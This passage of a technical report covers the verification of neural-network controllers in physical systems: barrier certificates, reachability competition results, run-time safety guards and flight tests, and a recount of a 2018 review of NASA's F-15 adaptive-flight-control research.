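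The model also leaves out parts of the real aircraft, such as the time an actuator takes to move. In *Stability, Convergence, and Verification and Validation Challenges of Neural Net Adaptive Flight Control*, Nguyen and Jacklin (2010) follow up their 2007 paper by examining whether the learning law is stable and converges, and how such unmodelled dynamics affect it. The simple proof permits learning at any speed, because the gain γ drops out of dV/dt. But Nguyen and Boskovic, in *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control*, found that a large adaptive gain can reduce the phase margin, the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. They propose adjusting the gain to keep the margin above a required level. Their analysis is less rigorous than the Lyapunov proof because it replaces the nonlinear controller with an approximately equivalent linear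 one, but it accounts for the loss of phase margin, which the proof misses.

In 2003, a group at West Virginia University proved that the network in one F-15 controller is globally asymptotically stable while it learns from a fixed set of data, meaning that its learning converges from any starting point. A failure in flight changes the data, so the proof does not cover the situation in which the network is most needed. To address this, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues added a monitor in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (2005). It calculates four Lyapunov-like functions as the network learns, each measuring how well the network's internal map represents the incoming data.

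They tested the monitor on ten-second runs from an F-15 simulator, with a failure at five seconds. When the left stabilator stuck at 3 degrees, the functions spiked and returned to near zero within about 2.5 seconds. When the aircraft lost half of its right aileron, recovery took longer. Liu and colleagues interpret the return to zero as a sign that the network has accommodated the failure. The functions do show that the network has fitted the new data, but unlike the V above, they don't include the tracking error, so the aircraft could still respond badly.

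### Learning the certificate

For most systems, nobody can guess a suitable function by hand. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common alternative, which is to use a second neural network as the barrier function. A learner trains this network to satisfy the barrier conditions on a sample of states, and a verifier searches all states for violations. Any violation is added to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none or time runs out.

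The braking loop with the half-second delay is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose that the vehicle drives at only 40% of the speed the network commands:

x_next = x − 0.2·f(p)

The state now consists of two numbers, the present distance x and the previous distance p.

1. The learner proposes h = x. The verifier finds x = 1 and p = 10, where the next distance is −1.
2. The learner proposes h = x − 0.2p, which excludes that state. The verifier finds x = 2 and p = 10, where h is 0. The next distance is 0, and h falls to −0.4.
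3. The learner proposes h = x − 0.5p, and the verifier finds no violation.

The last candidate works because f(p) never exceeds p, a property of the network that a verifier can prove separately:

h_next = x_next − 0.5x = 0.5x − 0.2·f(p) ≥ 0.5x − 0.25p = 0.5·h

As long as h ≥ 0, the vehicle's distance is at least half the previous one, so it cannot become negative.

The vehicle was safe all along, although the first two candidates failed. It could never have reached the state in step 1, because it moves at most 2 metres in half a second, so it can't get from 10 metres to 1. Samari and colleagues point out that, in general, failing to find a barrier function doesn't show whether a system is safe. If the search succeeds and the verifier is sound, the system is proven safe, however crude the training was.

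That last check is a universal claim, so the methods for proving properties of a single network apply. But the verifier has to handle the certificate, the controller and the dynamics together, which limits the size of the problems it can solve.

Relaxing the condition can make the search easier. A k-inductive barrier function may get worse by a limited amount on some steps, as long as it doesn't get worse overall across any k consecutive steps. Zhi and colleagues report that this reduced verification effort by an average of 25% on four standard control problems.

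### Computing where the loop can go

Reachability analysis checks safety without a certificate. It starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every state the loop can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over the steps calculated, whereas a barrier function covers all future time.

Each step starts from an approximation and makes it worse. Suppose the braking vehicle starts between 4 and 6 metres from the wall and is between 2 and 3 metres away after one step. Plain intervals ignore the link between distance and speed, so the verifier has to allow for a vehicle at 4 metres moving at 6 metres per second.

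| Step | True range (metres) | Range from intervals (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 1.5 | −1 to 3.5 |

The true range halves in width at each step, while the calculated range becomes 50% wider. After two steps, the verifier can no longer rule out a crash, even though a crash is impossible.

Better tools track how the speed depends on the distance. Some use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval. As with a single network, splitting the starting set into pieces also helps, mainly when there are few state variables.

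*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools in a yearly "friendly competition", which presents results without ranking them. The 12 benchmarks contain 23 separate problems. Together, the tools proved 14 and found counterexamples for 7. The table shows some of the harder problems and a simple one. It leaves out the fourth tool, immrax, which analyses a slightly different loop.

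| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Undecided |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Proved for a smaller starting set | Undecided | No result |
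| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

The cruise-control problem is the most similar to the braking example. The car in front suddenly slows down, and the tool has to show that a network with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four tools prove this within about three seconds. The proof covers only those five seconds and a narrow range of starting speeds.

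The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and the tool must follow it through 50 control steps. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables that vary.

The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten seconds the specification covers, and each step can add to the approximation error. CORA proved the property only after the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. In the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the set CORA calculated grew rapidly over time. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the safety condition, the only nonlinear one in the competition.

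The training method greatly affected how long CORA took on the robot-navigation problem. CORA needed 412 seconds for an ordinary network, whose weight updates used single points, and 2 seconds for a network of the same size and structure whose updates used whole sets of states.

Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, covers what happens when aircraft follow a network's advice, which proofs about ACAS Xu left open. One aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending towards it. Nine small networks advise the pilot every second, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The tools prove that it does for the two slowest of four rates of descent if the pilot always responds with the middle of the allowed accelerations, but only for the slowest if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

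The counterexamples for the two fastest descents don't show that the networks give bad advice, because no network could have passed these tests. At 25.5 feet per second from a gap of 129 feet, even the strongest climb in the model leaves a gap of about 99.5 feet after two seconds. The aircraft are also still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the test ends, so a violation doesn't mean that they nearly collided.

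Immrax models the network as adjusting its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, the other three tools prove that the controller meets its specification when it acts every 0.05 seconds, but in immrax the same controller fails under continuous feedback. A proof about the loop therefore depends on modelling the timing correctly.

Progress has been slower than in single-network verification. Sasaki and colleagues report that tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025 and improved mainly in speed. JuliaReach, for instance, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas verifiers have proved properties of single networks with millions of parameters. These methods are still far from being able to verify a controller that works from camera images.

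### When the disturbance is random

A barrier function can also bound the probability of failure. Zhi and colleagues study the same kind of fault as in the braking example, where the network acts on a disturbed reading while the system moves from its true state. They use a function B that is high where the danger is, with three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state
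- E[B(x_next)] ≤ B(x) for every state that is not unsafe, where E is the average over the random disturbance

A supermartingale is a sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. If the values of B form a supermartingale as the system runs, are never negative, and are at least 1 in every unsafe state, then starting B at 0.01 limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to 1%. If the system is stopped as soon as it becomes unsafe, and this happens with probability q, the expected value of B is, in the limit, at least q. That expected value can't exceed the starting value of 0.01, so q ≤ 0.01.

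For the original braking controller with a fresh random error at each reading, no such function gives a useful bound, because the vehicle eventually hits the wall with certainty. The repaired controller, which subtracts a metre from each reading, is more interesting. Suppose that at each reading, whatever happened before, there is at most a one-in-a-million chance that the error exceeds 1 metre. Suppose also that the vehicle parks after 10,000 readings, or 83 minutes. With n readings left, let

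B = n/1,000,000

and let B = 1 after a crash. At the next reading, a crash contributes at most one millionth to the average, and the remaining readings contribute at most (n − 1) millionths. The average is therefore at most n millionths, as the condition requires. B starts at 0.01, so the chance of a crash before parking is at most 1%.

By the 3/n rule, supporting the one-in-a-million figure with 95% confidence still takes about 3 million independent readings without a large error, as many as 300 complete runs contain. The certificate has not reduced the amount of testing, but it lets the engineer test the sensor on its own, without driving a car at a wall, as long as the test conditions match those on the road.

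Zhi and colleagues first try to prove that failure is impossible. If they can't, they look for a bound on the probability of failure over unlimited time, and if that bound is too weak, over a limited number of steps. They train the barrier network to agree with simulated failure rates, which improved the bounds by up to 47.5% over ordinary training. The verifier still checks the result, so a misleading simulation can loosen the bound but can't make it false. The verifier doesn't check the assumed distribution of the noise, however, so the bound may be false if that assumption is wrong.

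### Certificates from data

All of these certificates use a model of the dynamics, which engineers often don't have. Samari and colleagues distinguish two ways to work from recorded data instead. Indirect methods fit a model to the data and then certify the model. The gap between the model and the real system is hard to quantify, so these methods are mainly suited to linear systems and some special classes of nonlinear ones. Direct methods construct the certificate from the data without fitting a model, but they require an argument that the certificate also holds for states that weren't recorded.

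Suppose an engineer doesn't know how the braking vehicle responds to commands, but can place it at any distance and measure where it is half a second later. The engineer wants to show that this later distance is never negative. Three kinds of reason can justify trusting the result at distances that weren't measured, and they require very different amounts of effort.

**Statistics.** The engineer picks starting distances at random. If 299 in a row satisfy a condition fixed in advance, at most 1% of starting distances violate it, with 95% confidence. Fitting the certificate to the same data requires more samples. For a certificate with ten adjustable numbers, a standard bound for convex problems gives about 2,600. The larger weakness is that an invariance claim must hold at every step, and a closed loop may keep returning to the 1% of states where the condition fails, as the braking controller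 with the faulty sensor does near the wall.

A **Lipschitz bound** limits how fast the response changes as the start changes. Suppose moving the start by 1 centimetre changes the next distance by at most 1 centimetre. The engineer tests every 10 centimetres from 0 to 10 metres, so no start is more than 5 centimetres from a tested one. These 101 tests prove the condition for every start from 5 centimetres to 10 metres. Starts below 5 centimetres remain unproved because the safety margin there is too small. With six state variables, the same spacing would take about a trillion tests. The bound must also come from physical knowledge, since no finite set of measurements can establish it.

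If the engineer knows that starting farther away never makes the vehicle end up closer to the wall, a single test starting at the wall is enough. A vehicle that starts at the wall stays there, so every vehicle that starts farther back ends up at the wall or short of it. This argument takes by far the least work, but it depends entirely on the assumption. A network that commanded 40 metres per second at a distance of 15 metres would violate the assumption, and the test at the wall would not reveal this.

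## Run-time monitors and safety filters

Run-time assurance places a simple device between a network and the system it controls to refuse unsafe commands. For example, if a network commanded 40 metres per second at a distance of 15 metres, the device could prevent harm by refusing the command before it reached the brakes. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture around it should stop this from affecting safety.

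The engineer then has to verify the guard instead of the network, and the guard can be much simpler. The controller behind the guard may be a network, a person or anything else too complicated to verify. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, describes this arrangement. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls it the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

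### A speed limit for the braking controller

Let m = x + e be the faulty sensor's reading. The error e is at most 1 metre, so the true distance is at least m − 1, and a guard can cap the network's command:

u = min(f(m), 2·max(0, m − 1))

In half a second the vehicle moves at most max(0, m − 1) metres. This is never more than x, so the vehicle can't pass the wall. In the failing case x = 0.5 and m = 1.5, the guard cuts the speed from 1.5 to 1 metre per second, and the vehicle ends exactly at the wall instead of 25 centimetres past it.

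The argument uses no property of f, so it still holds after f is retrained, but it depends entirely on the error bound. Whenever the guard is limiting a moving vehicle, the next distance is x − (m − 1) = 1 − e, so an error of 1.2 metres puts the vehicle 20 centimetres past the wall. A statistical bound, such as one from conformal prediction, gives only a statistical guarantee.

When the bound fails, the network still affects how fast the vehicle can hit the wall. The original network triggers the guard only at readings below 2 metres, where the vehicle is slow. If a network always commanded 10 metres per second, a vehicle starting 4 metres away could hit the wall at 8.4 metres per second with the same error of 1.2 metres.

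### Switching to a trusted backup

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, adds a backup controller simple enough to verify by conventional means. At each reading, a switch checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe if the network stayed in control until the next reading. If not, the backup takes over at once, so it always starts from a state it can handle.

Suppose the braking vehicle has realistic brakes, which slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and is travelling at 10 metres per second. The network keeps control while the sensor reads at least 12.25 metres, which is the sum of 1 metre for the sensor error, 5 for the distance covered before the next reading and 6.25 for braking. At a reading of 12 metres, the backup takes over and stops the vehicle between 4.75 and 6.75 metres from the wall. The network can then resume at a lower speed, since at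 1 metre per second the reading only has to be at least about 1.6 metres.

Fighter aircraft use a similar design to avoid hitting the ground. As Skoog describes in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, the system predicts the escape path and the threat, determines whether the aircraft needs to evade, and then evades. It contains no learned component, and the pilot is the controller it guards against.

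### Shields from temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about behaviour over time, such as "the distance is always at least zero" or "whenever a pedestrian appears, the vehicle stops within three steps". A program can combine such a statement with a simplified model of the system to produce a table of permitted commands, called a shield.

Suppose the distance to the wall is a whole number of cells and the speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. Each command raises the speed by one, holds it or lowers it by one, and then the vehicle moves.

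1. The program marks every state beyond the wall as losing.
2. It also marks any state from which all the available commands lead to a losing state. These are speed 2 at distance 0 and speed 3 at distance 0 or 1, where even braking carries the vehicle through the wall.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes. The next round adds speed 3 at distance 2, because braking there leads to speed 2 at distance 0. The round after that adds nothing.

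The shield blocks every command that leads to a losing state. At distance 3 and speed 2, it blocks acceleration but lets the network hold its speed or brake. Simplex would allow only the backup's command once it had switched.

If the next state is uncertain, the shield permits a command only when every possible outcome is acceptable. The rule about pedestrians also requires the state to include a count of the steps that have passed. The table soon becomes unmanageable because ten quantities with 100 values each give 10²⁰ states.

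### Barrier-function filters

A barrier-function filter avoids the table by working with continuous quantities. It looks for the command closest to the network's that satisfies the barrier condition, which limits how fast the safety margin h can fall. If the state changes at the rate F(x) + G(x)u, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x)

This is a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise is a square and the condition is linear in u. Problems this small take little computing time, so the filter can solve a new one at every step.

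For example, a drone might be 3 metres from a wall when its network commands 5 metres per second towards the wall and 4 along it. With h equal to the distance and α = 1, the condition limits the speed towards the wall to 3 metres per second. The filter therefore reduces that speed from 5 to 3 and leaves the speed along the wall at 4.

The braking guard is the same filter with a single command. The discrete barrier condition with λ = 1 gives u ≤ 2x, and the guard replaces the unknown x with its lower bound. With λ = 0.5 the limit is max(0, m − 1), equivalent to subtracting a metre from every reading, and the vehicle slows at readings up to 11 metres instead of 2. The value of λ therefore determines how early the filter intervenes.

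The program has no solution if the brakes can't deliver the required command, so h has to allow for the braking distance.

### Safety cages and novelty detection

These guards all require the distance to obstacles. If only a camera and a neural network can supply that distance, there may be no bound on its error. A safety cage instead checks whether the image resembles the training data, which is a weaker test.

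Borg and colleagues recommended such cages to the car industry in 2018, as part of the Swedish research project SMILE. Borg later worked on SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes SMIRK's planned cage, which combines a trained anomaly detector with rules such as the laws of physics. If an image looks highly anomalous, SMIRK disregards the network's output and asks the driver to take over.

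One common detector is a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images, so it reconstructs unfamiliar images badly. The engineer sets a threshold on the reconstruction error, for instance one that 1% of familiar images exceed.

However, the network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and miss a pedestrian in an ordinary one, and the cage would let the ordinary image through. Testers can measure what share of errors a cage catches, but the cage does not support an invariance claim.

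*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK's learned component, which relies on novelty detection. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. This one has 34 items of evidence, even though the operating domain is minimal. The paper also reports that training on simulated images particularly limits the validity of the negative examples. This is a serious problem for a cage, because it learns what is familiar from simulated images and might treat an ordinary street as anomalous.

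### Guarding a network that learns from images

Reinforcement learning trains a network by letting it try actions and rewarding good results, so the network may take thousands of unsafe actions before it learns to avoid them. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that checks each action before the network takes it. An object detector locates the obstacles in each image, and a monitor derived from a machine-checked proof tests the proposed action. If the action is unsafe, the system replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one.

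For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, their condition amounts to

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B) < gap − ε

where v is the speed, a the proposed acceleration, T the longest time until the next decision, B the braking rate and ε an allowance for perception error. The left side is the distance covered before the next decision plus the braking distance after it. With v = 10, T = 1, B = 5, ε = 1 and a gap of 30 metres, an acceleration of 2 needs 25.4 metres and passes. An acceleration of 4 needs 31.6 metres, so the guard rejects it.

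Hunt and colleagues proved that a learner behind this guard never reaches an unsafe state, and that if the learner would otherwise converge to the best policy, it converges to the best safe one. The proof assumes that the detector never misplaces an object by more than ε, that the models of the surroundings and the controller are correct, and that a safe action always exists. The assumption about the detector is hard to meet with a real camera, because the vision network would have to stay within ε on every image. Hunt and colleagues nonetheless describe the assumptions as mild, and they leave work on the detector's robustness for later.

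They tested the guard on four simulated tasks. The table gives medians of at least four training runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions, no guard | Unsafe actions, guard | Final reward, no guard | Final reward, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting some objects, avoiding others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
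| Clearing up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, and the learner earns reward for clearing them up, so an unguarded learner can gain reward by colliding with obstacles. The zeros are a strong result for these tasks, but the scenes are simple drawings. One picture of each object and one background were enough to generate the detector's training images, but they would not be enough for a road.

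### Flight tests

*Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* lists limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps. Much of the hardware evidence comes from aircraft.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a collision-avoidance demonstration with two aircraft, one acting as the intruder. After an alert, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each generate a route. A guard predicts both aircraft's paths, assesses each route and selects one. The scenarios included a moving patch of bad weather and a deliberately defective network. In an earlier demonstration by Collins Aerospace, a similar guard intervened when a network steering an aircraft on the ground had a simulated defect.

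The guard in the collision demonstration assumes that the intruder broadcasts its position by radio, so it avoids the vision problem but does not cover aircraft without a working transmitter. Cofer gives no measured separations or failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the architecture can operate in flight but not how reliable it is.

The proofs that Cofer reports are about the network. A verifier showed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that is less than 2,750 metres away and flying in the same direction. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance, which is the kind of fault the guard has to catch.

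Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give much more detail about a guard they flew on a modified F-16 in September 2024. It uses barrier functions but no quadratic program, because calculating the necessary slopes would take too long for an aircraft model with eight state variables. Instead, the guard simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and takes h as the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the two commands:

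u = (1 − w)·u_pilot + w·u_backup, with w = e^(−βh)

When the aircraft is far from every limit, w is almost zero and the pilot has almost full control. At h = 0, w is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β determines how close the aircraft can get to a limit while the pilot still has most of the control.

The guard completed all 14 test points over five flights, although the pilot deliberately tried to break the altitude limits and cross a virtual fence. Even if these had been independent random tests, 14 passes would rule out only failure rates above 19%. The formal guarantee is also limited to a simplified aircraft, a point mass in still air. The real actuators were more complicated than the model, so the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g.

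The safety system in the F-16 tests guarded a human pilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) comes closer to the problem of learned components because it uses drones to test guarded neural controllers for inspecting spacecraft. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports about 80 hours of flight tests of camera-based collision avoidance at two outdoor sites. Even if a system flew 80 hours without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one every 27 hours.

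### False alarms and lost performance

A guard has to intervene when a command might be unsafe, so many of its interventions are unnecessary. When the braking vehicle takes a step from a random distance of up to 20 metres, the guard changes the command in 7 of 80 steps, but only 1 of the 80 would have hit the wall. The guard can't identify that step in advance because it has only the reading, not the true distance.

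Novelty detectors can raise frequent false alarms. At two images a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every six days if the images were independent, but they usually are not. It would also delay a real alarm by a second, or 10 metres of travel at full speed.

A safety filter can interfere less by intervening as late as possible. The F-16's ground-collision system acts only after a pilot would have acted, so it rarely disrupts normal flying. Acting this late leaves little room for error, however, so it requires an accurate model of the aircraft and the terrain.

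Guards can also make a system perform worse, though the results of Hunt and colleagues suggest that the loss can be small. Their guarded learner nearly doubled its reward in cruise control and lost only about 2% in the goal-finding task. The F-16 guard had clearer drawbacks, as it took effect relatively far from the altitude floor and made the aircraft bob up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limits. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but they chose to preserve the pilot's authority.

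### When there is no safe fallback

An aircraft cannot stop in flight as a braking vehicle can, so the F-16's backup manoeuvre is a turn, which works if there is enough space. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the turning radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so the guard must begin the turn at least that far from a fence straight ahead.

Handing control to a person is a weaker fallback. A driver moving at 20 metres per second who takes three seconds to respond travels 60 metres before reacting, so SMIRK's planned handover is a poor way to protect a pedestrian who is already close.

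The usual approach is to intervene while an escape route still exists, as Simplex does. This can fail if another vehicle moves into the escape route, so the engineer has to assume a limit on how others behave or keep several routes available. In heavy traffic, there may be no action that is safe against everything the other drivers could do.

### Faults in the guard

The guard can also fail. If a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses one such error in 1,000, the combination fails once in a million hours, provided the failures are independent. In the braking example they are not independent, because the network and the guard read the same sensor, and a large enough sensor error makes both fail. A separate sensor helps more than a second program using the same reading.

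Giving the guard its own software and hardware addresses other faults it could share with the system it protects. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests on small drones in which the guard runs independently of the autopilot, so an autopilot software crash need not disable the guard.

A guard is also easier to test than a network, because the tester can supply dangerous commands instead of waiting for rare ones. Cofer's defective network and the F-16 pilot's attacks on the limits both supplied such commands. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), which sets out safety requirements for a hypothetical formation flight, calls for testing the guard with a scripted controller as well as with the network. The flight would also carry a human safety pilot, ready to take over from the guard and the network.

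## The 2018 review that counted the three families

An engineer can estimate a learned component's failures, prove properties of it, certify the loop around it or guard it. To find out which of these approaches researchers had worked on, Borg and colleagues sorted published papers into their five kinds of solution. They concluded that probabilistic methods were "particularly popular" in the early 2000s and that test-case design appeared only after 2012. Both conclusions rest on a few dozen papers, so they depend a good deal on how the reviewers found and labelled them.

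### Collecting the papers

Most literature reviews search databases for fixed keywords. This works badly when communities use different words for the same problem, as they did here. Aircraft engineers in 2004 wrote about "adaptive controllers", while car engineers in 2016 wrote about "deep learning". Borg and colleagues instead used snowballing, in which a reviewer starts with a few relevant papers, scans their reference lists for older ones, looks up newer papers that cite them, and repeats both steps with each relevant paper found.

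The reviewers found 14 starting papers through Google Scholar and chose them to represent a variety of authors, publishers and venues. A paper qualified if it described the engineering of a system based on machine learning, concerned autonomous physical systems such as vehicles, and addressed verification, validation or safety analysis. In each round of the search, two researchers proposed candidates and two others checked them. After four rounds they had 64 papers.

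Publication peaked twice, with 29 papers from 2002 to 2007 and 25 from 2013 to 2016. Borg and colleagues report that neural flight controllers dominated the first peak and cars dominated the second. Another 19 papers, spread over the whole period, had no specific application.

The list contains some clerical errors. Two different papers share the number P58, so there are 65 entries, and four papers appear twice, so only 61 are distinct. Without the repeats, the peaks have 27 and 24 papers. "Dominated by cars" also overstates the share of car papers in the second peak. Judging by their titles, 9 of the 24 papers are about road vehicles, more than for any other application, but most are about robots, unmanned aircraft or learning systems in general.

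The starting papers had a large influence on the shape of the curve. Eleven of the 24 papers in the second peak were themselves starting papers, so citation tracing found only the other 13. The first peak contains 2 starting papers and 25 found by tracing. One of those two was a 2003 survey of NASA research, which Borg and colleagues included to lead them to work from the beginning of the millennium. None of the 14 starting papers dates from 2006 to 2012, when most of the dip between the peaks occurs. The dip may still be real, but a different starting set could have made it shallower. Borg and colleagues call the choice of starting papers a major threat to the validity of any snowballing review, and warn that groups of researchers who mainly cite each other can distort the result.

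### The flight-control programme behind the first peak

The first peak came largely from one programme, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System. The programme aimed to let pilots land safely after a major system failure or combat damage, according to SpaceNews. FlightGlobal reported that NASA also had airliners in mind.

Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* lists the organisations involved in the programme. NASA's Ames centre developed the concepts and its Dryden centre ran the flight tests. Boeing wrote the flight-control software, and the Institute for Scientific Research wrote the neural network software. West Virginia University, Georgia Tech and Texas A&M also took part.

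The system had two generations. doc.surf's *intelligent flight control system*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, dates the first flights to 2003. Engineers had trained the first-generation network beforehand on wind-tunnel data, and in flight its outputs went only to recording instruments, so a wrong output could do no harm. In the second generation, flown in 2005, the network learned during flight and its corrections reached the control surfaces.

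The second design was also harder to check because, as *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* explains, it reduced the gap between the intended and the actual response without working out what had caused the difference. If a network estimates how damage has changed an aircraft, an engineer can compare that estimate with the failure simulated in the test, but a network that only supplies corrections produces no such estimate.

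Before the first flights, FlightGlobal reported that the network would run on its own computer, separate from the three-channel computers that held the experimental control laws and the four-channel ones that normally flew the aircraft. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes the network's processor as "single-string", meaning that it had no backup.

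The F-15 led to so many papers about verification because the programme was also meant to produce a usable test process. According to a NASA fact sheet archived in October 2004, the flights, which covered a limited range of conditions and included simulated failures, should prove both the performance of the learning networks and the process for testing them. The Bayesian monitors and Lyapunov proofs for the aircraft were attempts to provide that process.

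Of the 27 papers in the first peak, 18 are linked by shared authors in a single chain that connects researchers at Ames, Dryden and West Virginia University. A paper on the monitor, one on its test results and one on certifying such controllers each count separately, so the peak reflects how much a few groups published more than how many groups were interested.

The US Air Force appears in the review only later, mainly through a 2014 report by Clark and colleagues on autonomous systems in general, which belongs to the second peak. The Air Force held three workshops, one each with industry, universities and government agencies, and identified four lasting problems: the number of possible situations, unpredictable surroundings, unintended behaviour in systems that adapt, and communication between people and machines. The report also recommended restraining systems while they operate, as run-time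 guards do. Clark co-wrote a 2015 paper on verifying controllers that learn, which the review lists under control theory.

Borg and colleagues suggest that carmakers could learn from the earlier aerospace work. Much of what they recommend comes from a book that Taylor edited in 2006 for a NASA-sponsored project. The book advises engineers developing a network to record the training data, structure and learning algorithm for each version they test. It also advises them to write separate requirements for the knowledge a network must contain and for how it acquires and uses that knowledge, and to test the two separately. None of this advice is specific to aircraft, so it should carry over well to cars.

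The technical methods are less likely to carry over to cars. The flight monitors tracked networks that kept learning from a few numerical signals, whereas a car's vision network usually receives images and stops learning before delivery. Borg and colleagues mostly limit their discussion to fixed networks and leave those that keep learning to future work.

### Recounting the solutions by date

The review lists the papers that propose each kind of solution but doesn't break them down by year. The table below is this report's own count by year, based on the dates in the reference list. The numbers in brackets correct a probable error in two entries.

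| Solution | Before 2002 | 2002–2007 | 2008–2012 | 2013–2016 | 2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic methods | 0 | 6 (7) | 1 | 2 (1) | 0 | 9 |
| Control theory | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Formal methods | 1 | 3 (2) | 2 | 1 (2) | 1 | 8 |
| Test-case design | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Process guidelines | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The repeated papers don't affect these numbers, because each appears at most once in the list of solutions. That list covers 34 of the 61 papers. Another paper, about a test drive from Italy to China, has its own category, and the remaining 26 have no solution listed.

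The review probably swapped the categories of papers P53 and P54 by accident, since their numbers are consecutive and each paper fits the other's category. P53 is the 2005 paper by Gupta and colleagues on the F-15 confidence monitor. The review lists it under formal methods, although its title ends with "Using a Bayesian Approach" and the review's definition of probabilistic methods mentions Bayesian analysis. P54 is *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2015 paper by Scheibler and colleagues, who used a solver to check a network. The review lists it under probabilistic methods. Correcting the swap leaves the totals unchanged, but probabilistic methods then go from seven papers in the first peak to one in the second, instead of from six to two.

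The two papers are still swapped in the peer-reviewed version, which Borg and colleagues published in the *Journal of Automotive Software Engineering* in January 2019. That version also fills in a column, mostly blank in the preprint, for the number of different proposals of each kind rather than the number of papers. Formal methods have the most proposals, with eight, although probabilistic methods have the most papers. Control theory and probabilistic methods have seven proposals each, followed by test-case design with five and process guidelines with four.

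### Were probabilistic methods especially popular?

In the first peak, probabilistic methods lead control theory by six papers to five, or by seven to five after the correction. In 2003 Yerramalla and colleagues published a Lyapunov analysis of the network in an adaptive flight controller. The review does not list this paper, the other one numbered P58, under any solution, perhaps because of the duplicate number. Counting it as control theory would narrow the lead to seven to six.

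Even this small lead disappears if groups are counted instead of papers. Every one of the five control papers from 2002 to 2007 shares an author with one of the probabilistic papers. If papers with a common author count as one group, both families have the same four groups behind them:

| Group | Probabilistic papers | Control papers |
|---|---|---|
| Schumann, Gupta, Jacklin and others | 3 (4) | 1 |
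| Liu, Cukic, Yerramalla and others | 1 | 1 |
| Broderick | 1 | 1 |
| Zakrzewski and others | 1 | 2 |

In the early 2000s, a few groups used both probabilistic and control-theoretic methods, often on the same aircraft, and one of them wrote more papers about its monitor. So there was no separate probabilistic community that outnumbered a control-theory one.

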